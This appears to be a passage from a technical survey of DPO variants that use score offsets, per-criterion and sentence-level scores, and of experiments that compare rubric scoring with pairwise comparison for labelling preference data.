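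At the start of training, a pair's weight is $\sigma(\Delta)$, so the offset can at most double the usual 0.5. The effect is larger later in training. At a margin of 3, plain DPO gives a pair a weight of only 0.05, while a pair with an offset of 3 still has a weight of 0.5. The loss keeps shrinking after the margin passes the offset, so training does not stop there.

Amini and colleagues mostly set $f$ to the logarithm and $\alpha$ to 1. Writing $g$ for the score gap, the loss then simplifies to

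$$\mathcal{L}=\log\big(1+g\,e^{-m}\big)$$

Plain DPO is the case $g=1$. The initial weight is $g/(1+g)$, which is 0.09 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.86 for a gap of 6. Pairs with a gap below 1 have a negative offset and count for less than they would in plain DPO. The units of the scores matter because multiplying every score by 100 adds about 4.6 to every offset, even though the judge's opinion hasn't changed.

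Amini and colleagues trained DPO and ODPO on the same pairs, so any gain comes from the offsets. In one experiment they steered GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to provide the labels, the offsets and the final scores. They tried many values of $\beta$ and kept the results that no other result beat on both sentiment and closeness to the starting model. ODPO produced all of these with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% with 7,500. In a second experiment, on toxicity, DPO barely improved the model with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while ODPO cut toxicity almost by half. The two methods were much closer with 10,000 pairs, so offsets seem to help most when pairs are scarce.

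The third experiment used something closer to ordinary feedback, human scores from 1 to 7 for summaries of forum posts. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries of 100 test posts, and ODPO beat DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so only the 62% is clearly above an even split. The gain with human ratings was therefore small at best, compared with a clear gain with exact classifier scores.

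### Score gaps on UltraFeedback

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared several ways of using score gaps on the binarised UltraFeedback. The gaps there come from the overall scores, so the experiment tests whether the size of a gap helps, and leaves open whether separate criteria do. These are the results for a Llama model with three billion parameters:

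| Loss | Win rate against plain DPO (UltraRM) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | – | 11.7% | 75.5 |
| Offset of 1 for every pair | 54.9% | 11.7% | 75.8 |
| Score gap as the offset | 61.3% | 12.4% | 77.5 |
| Loss multiplied by the score gap | 53.7% | 11.0% | 77.1 |
| Offset from comparisons of strength | 62.4% | 14.2% | 78.9 |

The first four rows use the same pairs and labels. The score gap did better than a constant offset, so its size carried useful information. However, the judge in the second column, UltraRM, is a reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, so it may favour the same kinds of response that scored highly in that dataset. On AlpacaEval the lead over plain DPO is 0.7 points, about as large as the uncertainty in each figure.

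Multiplying the loss by the score gap has the same effect as showing the model a pair several times. This did little to improve the responses, though it raised the RewardBench score almost as much as the offset did.

The last row is the paper's own method, DPO-PoP. Chittepu and colleagues argue that people interpret rating scales differently, even when they agree on which response is better. Instead of a number, an annotator looks at two preference pairs and decides which preference is stronger. The loss for the stronger pair uses the weaker pair's margin as its offset:

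$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PoP}}=-\log\sigma\big(m_{\text{strong}}-\bar m_{\text{weak}}\big)$$

The bar means that training treats this margin as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its preference on the weaker pair. For stability, a slowly updated copy of the model supplies the margin, and the method clips it to between 0 and 10.

The strength comparisons in the table came from the UltraFeedback scores. In a more realistic run with 5,000 pairs, GPT-4.1-mini labelled which preferences were stronger. UltraRM rated the resulting model's responses above plain DPO's 65% of the time, compared with 58% for score-gap offsets.

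DPO-PoP, however, trained on twice as many examples as the baselines, because its dataset held two for every original pair. In a smaller experiment with 7,500 original pairs and an equal number of DPO-PoP examples, its win rate against plain DPO was 57%, below the 60% for score-gap offsets. Doubling the DPO-PoP examples raised its win rate to 71%, and doubling them again raised it to 77%. The new labels may be good, but much of the headline gain probably comes from more training.

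### Judgements of strength from people

Annotators can also record how strongly they prefer the better response at the moment they choose it. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, used such labels from the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They also allowed for prompts on which feedback is less certain. One version of their loss is

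$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{m-\tau k}{q(x)}\right)$$

where $k$ is the strength label, $\tau$ converts it into an offset, and $q(x)$ is a scale for the prompt, between 0.5 and 2. Suppose again that the margin is 0.5 and the offset 0.3. The gradient weight is 0.45 if $q$ is 1, about 0.24 if $q$ is 2, and about 0.80 if $q$ is 0.5. Training therefore moves less on prompts with a large scale.

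Most prompts in these datasets have only one pair, which is not enough to estimate a separate scale for each prompt, so Khorasani and colleagues fitted a small network that predicts the scale from features of the prompt. To get its training data, they first trained five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measured each model's margins on the remaining fifth. The method needs six training runs, whereas DPO needs one. A large $q$ might reflect uncertain annotators, a difficult task or errors by the auxiliary models.

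Their best version, which also divides each response's log-ratio by its length, beat matched DPO in 68.0% and 65.3% of comparisons on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts. On AlpacaEval its length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO. That is the largest gain over DPO of any offset method here, but the offset, the prompt scale and the treatment of length all changed at once. SimPO, an existing method that also averages over length, scored 15.3%, so the treatment of length alone probably doesn't explain the gain. However, SimPO also drops the reference model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

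### When the numbers are unreliable

An offset treats equal score gaps as equal differences in quality, even though moving from 1 to 2 may mean that a response stopped being dangerous, while moving from 4 to 5 may mean that it gained a nicer ending. Ties are also common. Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, report that GPT-4 rated the two responses about equally in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs.

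Large scoring errors do more harm when the loss uses the scores than in plain DPO, because the worst errors tend to get the most weight. For example, some UltraFeedback responses received a 10 instead of a 1. If one of them is chosen over a response with a 5, the label is wrong under either loss, but a logarithmic offset also raises the pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.83.

Researchers disagree on which pairs should count for more. ODPO gives more weight to wide gaps, whereas *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) takes margins from a reward model and amplifies the pairs where they are narrow. The threshold between narrow and wide has to be searched for on held-out data. *SP^2DPO* (2026) leaves the target unchanged and gives each pair its own $\beta$, which a language model sets before training by analysing how informative the pair is. *iREPO* puts its log-odds target $t$ into a squared loss, $(m-t)^2$.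 If $t$ is 0.3 and the margin is 0.5, training pushes the margin down, which an offset never does. A badly calibrated target therefore does harm whether it is too high or too low.

A score gap also leaves out the absolute level of quality. A 9 against a 7 and a 4 against a 2 both have a gap of 2, but the model shouldn't learn to imitate the 4. Nath and colleagues account for this by sorting scores into accepted (7 or more out of 10), partially accepted and rejected (below 4). If both responses are rejected, their loss penalises the worse one without rewarding the other. They chose the thresholds and most of the weights by hand. They compared their method only with methods other than DPO, so its benefit over DPO is unknown.

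The term "adaptive margin" can mislead, because such a margin does not always depend on a judge's scores. In α-DPO, for instance, the offset depends on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the responses. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) gives α-DPO's gradient, which has the same form as ODPO's.

### Offsets from the other criteria

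An aggregate gap hides which criterion produced it. MODPO, or multi-objective DPO, keeps the criteria apart by taking the labels from one criterion and the offset from all the others. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start from DPO's formula for the reward and apply it to a weighted sum of all the criterion rewards. They solve for the reward on criterion $k$ and insert it into Bradley-Terry:

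$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[m-\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\big(r_j(y_w)-r_j(y_l)\big)\Big]\right)$$

The weights $w$ add up to 1, and $y_w$ is the better response on criterion $k$. If the other criteria also favour $y_w$, the offset is positive and training has to raise the margin further. If they favour the other response, the offset is negative and the pair has little effect.

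In the coding example from the previous section, suppose that ten points equal one unit of reward, the three criteria have equal weights, and the labels come from the docstring criterion. Response A is then chosen, with a lead of 5 units. It leads by 1.5 on one of the other criteria and trails by 8 on the other, so the offset is about −2.17. At the start of training, the input to the sigmoid is 6.5 and the weight on the step is 0.0045, compared with 0.5 for plain DPO on the docstring label.

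MODPO gives this pair almost no weight, but it still pushes slightly towards A, even though B has the higher mean. In theory, the margin should settle at −0.5, in favour of B. The theory assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry, under which B would win the docstring comparison 0.7% of the time. Those rare labels would carry a weight of about 3 each, enough to outweigh all the labels for A. A rubric that always labels the higher score as the winner never produces them. The guarantee can therefore fail on pairs whose criteria conflict, which are the pairs that give people a reason to use MODPO.

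Anyone who has every criterion score can train without preference data. Zhou and colleagues note that random labels can be used instead, because they act as a dummy criterion. With labels split evenly between the two responses, the value inside the sigmoid settles at zero, so the margin settles at the weighted score gap.

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 question-and-answer examples with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and compared it with two baselines that used the same data. One baseline, DPO loss weighting, mixed the two sets of labels and weighted their losses, which amounts to the pooling described in the previous section. The other trained one DPO model per criterion and averaged the models' weights. When two existing reward models supplied the labels and scores, MODPO consistently reached better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than either baseline.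 This is probably because a reward model learns from many labels how large a difference is, whereas a pooled label records only its direction. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that learning from two noisy sets of labels at once may hinder training.

MODPO did about as well as reinforcement learning on the same objectives, and took 4.0 GPU-hours per model, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. But each weighting needs its own model, so six weightings take about 24 GPU-hours, plus the time for the reward model. The method doesn't determine which weighting is right. A small $w_k$ also magnifies everything inside the brackets, so at 0.1, an error of 0.2 in the weighted offset becomes 2. In the experiments on long answers, the reward models used in training also scored the results, and no people judged the results of either task.

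### Whole lists and mixtures of criteria

With four scored responses to a prompt, a single pair wastes two of them. λ-DPO, the listwise method mentioned in the previous section, trains on all four. It first turns the log-ratios $s(y)$ into probabilities over the list, then builds a target from the criteria and compares the two:

$$P_\theta(y_i)=\frac{e^{\beta s(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s(y_j)}},\qquad p^\lambda(y_i)=\sum_k\lambda_k\,p^{(k)}(y_i),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\sum_i p^\lambda(y_i)\log P_\theta(y_i)$$

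Each criterion $k$ contributes a distribution $p^{(k)}$ that gives better responses more probability, and the weights $\lambda$ mix these distributions. With only two responses and win-or-lose labels, the resulting loss is the pooled-label loss from the previous section.

The gradient step adjusts each response's log-probability in proportion to $p^\lambda(y_i)-P_\theta(y_i)$, the target probability minus the model's. Suppose helpfulness gives four responses the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and honesty gives them 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Weighting the two equally gives targets of 0.35, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.10. If the model starts at 0.25 for every response, the adjustments are proportional to +0.10, +0.10, −0.05 and −0.15. Each adjustment reaches zero when the model matches the target, so the loss has a finite optimum.

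The builder has to decide how to convert scores into probabilities. A common choice is the softmax, which makes each probability proportional to $e^{S/T}$ for some temperature $T$. For scores of 5, 4, 4 and 2, the best response gets a probability of 0.79 at a temperature of 0.5 but only 0.41 at a temperature of 2. The scores don't determine the right temperature, so calibration matters here as much as it does with offsets.

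*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* reports average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning after training on UltraFeedback. λ-DPO beat DPO by 2.5 points on a Llama model with one billion parameters, and by 1.0 to 4.8 points on three other models. But DPO learned from pairs and λ-DPO from whole lists, so the baseline did not have the same responses. An ablation on the smallest Llama model helps to separate the two effects:

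| Training | Average of six tests | Average without WSC273 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.69 | 38.14 |
| Lists, one criterion at a time | 45.53–45.78 | 40.57–40.72 |
| Lists, equal mixture of four criteria | 46.23 | 40.46 |
| Lists, learned weights | 46.82 | 41.17 |

Using a single criterion achieved about three quarters of the gain over DPO, so most of the gain comes from the lists. Mixing the criteria added 0.45 to 0.70 points, but this depends on one small test, WSC273, which has 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. The equal mixture got about 11 more of them right than the best single criterion. Without that test, each single criterion did slightly better than the mixture.

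The learned weights did best, but the method finds them by modelling how downstream accuracy depends on $\lambda$, a kind of tuning not used for the other rows. The result is still a reason to be cautious about equal weights, which assume that every criterion matters equally for every task.

The paper also presents λ-DPO as a way to let users change the trade-off after training. However, $\lambda$ affects only the target in the loss above, and the model never receives it as input. The loss is also linear in $\lambda$, so drawing the weights uniformly at random during training gives, on average, the same loss as setting them all equal. To learn a different response for each setting, a model would need to receive the weights in its prompt or in some other form.

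### Scores for each sentence

All the losses so far apply one weight to an entire response, so in the hotel example they would still train the model towards response A's overlong summary. Li, He and colleagues (2024) address this in *2D-DPO* by scoring each sentence separately. They built a dataset, HelpSteer-2D, by splitting the responses in HelpSteer2 into sentences, with special rules for code and tables. GPT-4 then scored every sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate prompt for each aspect.

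A weighted sum of the five aspect scores gives each sentence a multiplier $r$. The method takes the $N$ highest-scoring sentences of the chosen response and the $N$ lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one, where $N$ is the number of sentences in the shorter response. It matches them in pairs and applies a DPO loss to each:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{2D}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,r_{w,k}\,s(y_{w,k})-\beta\,r_{l,k}\,s(y_{l,k})\big)$$

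Here $s(y_{w,k})$ is the log-ratio of one sentence. The factor $r$ scales that sentence's contribution to the gradient, so training raises the probability of better sentences in the chosen response faster.

The published code maps the scores to multipliers between 1 and 2, so a chosen sentence with the lowest score on every criterion gets half the multiplier of a perfect one, unless the selection step removes it. In the hotel example, A has 13 sentences and B has 14. The selection step keeps all of A's sentences, including the overlong summary, and removes only B's best sentence.

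Li and colleagues say that better parts of the rejected response should receive less optimisation, but in their formula and code the multiplier rises with the score for the rejected response too. Unless someone inverts the scores beforehand, training pushes a good sentence in the rejected response down harder than a bad one. The selection step helps only when the rejected response is the longer one.

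Li and colleagues compared all methods on the same prompts and responses. Their 1D-DPO uses sentence scores for helpfulness only, while 2D-DPO uses them for all five aspects. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Model and method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 7.28 |
| Qwen2-7B, 1D-DPO | 29.8 | 31.1 | 7.31 |
| Qwen2-7B, 2D-DPO | 30.3 | 31.5 | 7.43 |
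| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 25.9 | 31.7 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-8B, 1D-DPO | 26.7 | 31.8 | 7.34 |
| Llama-3-8B, 2D-DPO | 27.0 | 32.1 | 7.44 |

Sentence scores added 0.4 and 0.8 points on Arena-Hard, and the other four aspects added 0.5 and 0.3. The order is the same in every column, which is encouraging, but the uncertainty on each Arena-Hard figure is about two points. Changing $\beta$ mattered more than either addition. Across five values, 2D-DPO on Qwen2-7B scored between 27.4 and 30.3, with the best score at 0.2. Li and colleagues also used 0.2 for DPO, which may not be its best value.

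The experiment also lacks two controls. A run with five aspects but no division into sentences would show how much the aspects help on their own. A run with identical scores for every sentence would show whether 1D-DPO gains from the scores or just from splitting the loss into many small comparisons. Li and colleagues used a heuristic search to set the aspect weights at 0.4 for correctness, 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.1 for each of the others.

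Sentence scores suit local faults, such as a false statement or a needless repetition. Some criteria can only be judged across the whole response. In the hotel example, response B has too many positive reviews, but no single review is at fault.

The main drawback is the amount of annotation. The two hotel responses have 27 sentences between them and need 135 scores, whereas a holistic judge gives one verdict. Five people checked GPT-4's scores on 500 examples, and the share that a majority accepted ranged from 85% for completeness to 99% for safety. To reduce the annotation work, Li and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model to predict the scores. It matched the labels 99.6% of the time for safety but only 71.5% for clarity. Three rounds of training with its scores and 1,000 prompts raised Qwen2-7B from 25.1 to 30.7 on Arena-Hard, about the same as a single round with GPT-4's scores.

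## Whether scoring by criteria labels responses more accurately than comparing them

The methods in the last two sections start from scores a judge has already given. Without training a model on the labels, researchers can test whether those scores identify the better response more often than comparing the responses directly would.

Testing which method labels responses more accurately requires an independent standard of quality, which is hard to find because a rubric and a holistic comparison each amount to a definition of quality. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways around this problem. The first is to check whether judges agree with each other, though they may agree because they all react to the same irrelevant feature. The second is to use an outside standard, such as a known correct answer. The third is to produce responses of deliberately different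 quality and see which method recovers the intended order.

### The case for each method

A judge using a rubric has to consider every criterion, including routine ones such as whether a summary has two sentences. Anyone who disputes a label can also find the criterion that led to it and check that criterion separately.

The weakness of scoring by criteria is that somebody has to list the right ones in advance. Experienced readers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that they would struggle to define, and a rubric leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. The scores may also be less independent than they look, so ten scores may reflect far fewer than ten separate judgements. Yang and colleagues cite research on the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the score on each criterion.

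The case for comparison goes back to Thurstone's observation in 1927 that people can tell two things apart more reliably than they can assign a value to one. A judge scoring responses out of 5 has to keep a stable idea of what a 4 looks like, which isn't necessary when comparing two responses directly. A comparison can also reflect qualities that the written criteria leave out, and it can separate responses that would get the same score on a coarse scale.

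However, a forced choice produces a winner even when two responses are almost equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) studied two small GPT models that compared responses and also scored them separately. The separate scores differed by an average of only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. On many questions where the scores were almost the same, the pairwise verdict often flipped when the model judged again. An unstable verdict may be reasonable when two responses are equally good, but a DPO dataset with one verdict per pair records it the same way as a clear win.

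Comparing responses may also make AI judges easier to mislead. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) finds that features the judge favours, but which are unrelated to quality, can flip pairwise verdicts, and that absolute scores are less affected. DPO on the flipped verdicts would train the model to produce those features.

Scoring responses and comparing them can give different answers even when the human judges make no mistakes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to experiments since 1971 in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating. They also note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Naming a criterion in a rubric doesn't remove this ambiguity, so the rubric needs to define it too.

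### A direct test with lawyers

JudgmentBench has 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or explaining what a merger means for employees' shares. The tasks and their rubrics come from Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms. Each rubric has 2 to 26 criteria, which award points for required content and deduct them for faults such as invented facts. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, supplied 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements.

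Yang and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good and intermediate versions of the documents that the lawyers judged, varying analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance together. For each task, a lawyer received one document at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in all three pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

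The first measure of success is the rank correlation between the intended order of the three levels and their order when the judgements on a task are pooled. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and 0 on average for random rankings. The second measure is the share of individual judgements that favour the better document, with tied rubric scores counting as half.

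| | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Judgements that favour the better document | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

Comparison did better on both measures, and the 95% confidence interval for the 12.7-point difference in the second row runs from 6.7 to 18.6 points. The correlation of 0.908 makes individual verdicts look more accurate than they were, because the lawyers made about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels within a task. If 17 independent verdicts are each right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Many preference datasets have only one verdict per pair, so the 66.9% is a better guide to the quality of DPO labels than the correlation.

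Pooling helped the rubric scores much less. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from different levels on individual criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the better document won only slightly more often than it lost. Between excellent and good documents, for example, it got more points in 13.3% of all comparisons and fewer in 11.1%. In a sample of five rubrics, most items concerned completeness, so two documents that both mentioned a required point could receive the same credit even if one analysed it far better. A different rubric might have done better, and the experiment can't separate the faults of these rubrics from those of rubrics in general.

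The time saved also depends on the number of responses. To label a single pair, a lawyer has to apply the rubric twice, which takes about 9.5 minutes at the median speed, while comparing the two responses directly takes 1.9. But scores for $n$ responses give labels for all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so six responses take about 28 minutes to score and about 29 to compare in all fifteen pairs. A lawyer who sees only one pair may take longer to compare it than these times suggest, because each document in the experiment appeared in two comparisons and the lawyer had already read it by the second.

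### How much of the advantage is length?

In 99.3% of the pairs the lawyers compared, the better document was also the longer one. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker document in each of 300 pairs to be longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged the pairs again. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

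A simple model splits the original win rate into an even chance, a part $L$ associated with length and a remainder $Q$. Reversing which document is longer reverses only the sign of $L$:

$$0.5+Q+L=0.703,\qquad 0.5+Q-L=0.437$$

Subtracting the equations gives $L=0.133$, and adding them gives $Q=0.070$. Length therefore accounts for about two thirds of the advantage over chance, and the excellent document would win about 57% of comparisons between documents of equal length. That is not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. However, the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring on the rewritten documents.

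Length and quality are hard to separate here because a longer memo may cover more exceptions, and the rewriting may have improved the weaker documents in other ways. Still, the experiment supports comparison much less strongly than the headline figures suggest. The lawyers may also have been faster partly because they used length as a shortcut.

Eight AI judges also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the better document in 89.0% of cases when it compared documents directly and in 46.5% when it used rubric scores. Length may have helped these judges too, and so may traces of style left by the prompts for each quality level.

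For GPT-5.4, much of the problem came from how the rubric combined points. The points it awarded rose with quality, averaging 9.4 for intermediate documents, 9.9 for good ones and 10.3 for excellent ones. Its average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 and 3.0, possibly because longer documents have more places for errors. The totals were therefore almost flat, at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent documents above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' rankings.

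### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

An older experiment found a much smaller difference between the two kinds of feedback. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate both responses in a pair on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and then say which response was better and by how much. They trained separate reward models on the ratings and the preferences, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

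| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained on preferences scored almost the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the loss uses all the information in the annotations, including the strength of each preference. The model that used all five attributes scored 0.6 points lower than the one that used only helpfulness, even though its attribute weights came from a search over RewardBench itself.

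Combining ratings and preferences worked best, apparently because preferences capture differences that ratings miss. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In a follow-up, the second stage used ratings converted into preferences and the score was only 92.9, so the gain to 93.7 came from the new judgements and not just from training in two stages.

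These preferences also involved criteria, though. The annotators had just rated both responses, and their guidelines put instruction-following first, followed by correctness, formatting and clarity, so they were applying something close to the lexicographic rule described earlier. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether judges should give ratings or preferences than about whether they should have criteria.

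### Comparing the responses on each criterion

A judge can also combine the two methods by comparing the responses one criterion at a time. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,785 pairs from BigCodeReward, a set of coding tasks in which people chose between two solutions or called a tie. All the judges were versions of Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

A holistic comparison matched the human choice 60.4% of the time. Five existing rubric methods, which score each solution separately, matched it 48.1% to 55.0% of the time. People chose the first solution in 45.0% of cases, so always picking it would have been nearly as accurate as the weakest rubric method. When Li and colleagues changed the best of the five to compare the two solutions on each criterion, its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 61.8%.

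This result helps to separate the effect of comparing solutions from that of using criteria, since other experiments change both at once. Moving from separate scores to comparisons gained 6.8 points, while adding criteria to a judge that already compared the solutions gained only 1.4. The new version also used a model instead of a weighted sum to turn the criterion verdicts into a final choice, but that doesn't explain the 6.8-point gain, because the same kind of final judge reached at most 53.3% when it worked from separate scores.

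The separate scores were yes/no answers, however, which may partly explain why they did poorly. If both programs draw a chart but one chart is much clearer, they tie on a yes/no item about drawing a chart, whereas a comparison can capture the difference. A graded scale might also capture some of it, but the experiment did not include one.

The full method, CriterAlign, works in several steps:

1. A model writes criteria for the task after seeing both solutions.
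2. A judge decides which solution is better on each criterion, or answers that they tie or that there isn't enough evidence.
3. The model splits tied criteria into narrower ones, and the judge compares the solutions again.
4. The judge repeats every comparison with the solutions in the opposite order, and the method discards any criterion on which the verdict changes.
5. A final judge reads the remaining verdicts and chooses a solution or a tie.

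The fourth step deals with a strong preference for whichever solution came first. Before this step, the first solution won 44.4% of criterion verdicts and the second won 31.5%. Afterwards, the first won 40.3% and the second won 42.0%.

Li and colleagues also gave the judge written guidance on what people care about in code. Another model produced this guidance by reading a separate fifth of the dataset and summarising where human choices differed from the holistic judge's. A holistic judge can use the same guidance, so the comparison is fairest when both judges have it. The table includes a second test, WebDevJudge, which covers web development.

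| Judge | BigCodeReward | WebDevJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores on each criterion | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| Holistic comparison | 60.4% | 65.0% |
| Comparison on each criterion | 62.2% | 68.0% |
| Holistic comparison, with guidance | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| Comparison on each criterion, with guidance | 66.3% | 68.7% |

When both methods are given guidance, scoring by criteria scores 1.9 points higher than direct comparison on one test and 1.0 higher on the other. That is a modest gain for the work involved, which on BigCodeReward meant collecting about 20 criterion verdicts per pair and then checking each one with the responses in the opposite order.

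The criteria can also introduce errors. In one example, a criterion was whether the user could change a program's settings while it was running. Neither program allowed this, but the judge still gave the point to the one it favoured on other criteria, an error that resembles the halo effect. Li and colleagues could find the mistake because the verdict on that criterion was recorded.

### Rubrics that make the judge worse

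A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two small judges, one from Tulu 3 and one from Qwen3, and tested them on pairs in which the worse response has the more attractive style. Each base model wrote its own rubrics, with some reasoning and a list of yes/no questions. GPT-5 rated the rubrics, and the test used 300 pairs that each had at least one good and one bad rubric.

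| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu 3 judge | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |
| High quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |

A random rubric barely changed the judges' accuracy, but a bad one lowered it by about 11 or 12 points. The benefit of a good rubric is harder to interpret. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the chosen response from the rejected one, so it may have rated some highly because they pointed towards the right answer. Someone labelling new pairs doesn't know the right answer, so they can't select rubrics this way.

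C2 trains a judge to recognise misleading rubrics. It starts with pairs whose correct label $l$ is already known and measures how strongly the judge favours the correct response over the other, $\bar l$:

$$m(r)=\log p(l\mid r)-\log p(\bar l\mid r)$$

Here $r$ is a rubric, and $m_\emptyset$ is the margin without one. A rubric is helpful if $m(r)>\max(0,m_\emptyset)$ and misleading if $m(r)<\min(0,m_\emptyset)$. Suppose the judge gives the correct response a probability of 60% without a rubric, so that $m_\emptyset$ is about 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 80% has a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. One that lowers it to 30% has a margin of −0.85 and is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still picks the correct response.

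For each pair of responses, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled 16 rubrics and kept the most helpful and the most misleading. They used DPO to train a rubric-writing model on these, with the helpful rubric as chosen and the misleading one as rejected. They used reinforcement learning to train a judge model to label a rubric as helpful or not before judging the pair. On new pairs, the judge uses a rubric if it labels it helpful, and otherwise judges the pair without one.

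This made the judge much harder to mislead. When the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of an ordinary Qwen3 judge fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. The weaker Tulu 3 judge also became more stable, but it did slightly worse than an ordinary judge when 90% of the rubrics were good, apparently because it rejected some useful ones. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as a judge without rubrics, but it was still about two points ahead when the ordinary judge used the same number of tokens on repeated votes.

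### From accurate labels to a better model

Label accuracy measures how many pairs a judge mislabels, but what DPO learns also depends on which pairs those are. Suppose two judges each label 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and the better response is the longer one in half the pairs. The first judge's errors are random, so the chosen response is longer in about 50 pairs. The second judge errs only by choosing the longer response when it is worse, so the chosen response is longer in 70 pairs. The two datasets are equally accurate, but the second also trains the model to write longer responses.

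Random labelling errors mostly weaken the preference the model learns. For a set of similar pairs, the earlier formula for pooled labels gives a target margin of 0.70 at the lawyers' 66.9% accuracy and 0.17 at the rubrics' 54.2%, both in favour of the better response. More data can compensate for random errors, but it reinforces a consistent bias towards length.

Measured accuracy also depends on whose labels count as correct. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a dataset about harmful content, the majority label changed for 18.6% of the prompts. A judge that matched the original labels perfectly would have reproduced those doubtful labels.

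Two experiments used the labels to train models with DPO. Wang and colleagues trained one model on their annotators' preferences and another on pairs made from the same annotation project's helpfulness ratings. The model trained on preferences had a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 40.4%, compared with 32.6% for the model trained on converted ratings and 38.1% for the model before DPO. On Arena-Hard, the preference-trained model again beat the ratings-trained one, 52.8 to 47.7, though both scored below the starting model's 55.7. This is evidence against turning separate ratings into pairs. However, the ratings covered only helpfulness, and the preferences had gone through extra filtering that removed pairs on which annotators disagreed, so the result doesn't show that a good rubric would also do worse.

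Kawabata and Sugawara had their judges choose between responses from the model being trained, then ran DPO on 20,000 of the resulting pairs. Judge accuracy in the table is an average over four tests. On two of them, random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model and source of labels | Judge accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before DPO | – | 12.8% | 13.3% |
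| Tulu 3, judge without rubrics | 55.0% | 19.0% | 21.3% |
| Tulu 3, C2 | 58.3% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3, before DPO | – | 37.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3, judge without rubrics | 74.7% | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3, C2 | 78.5% | 40.9% | 74.6% |

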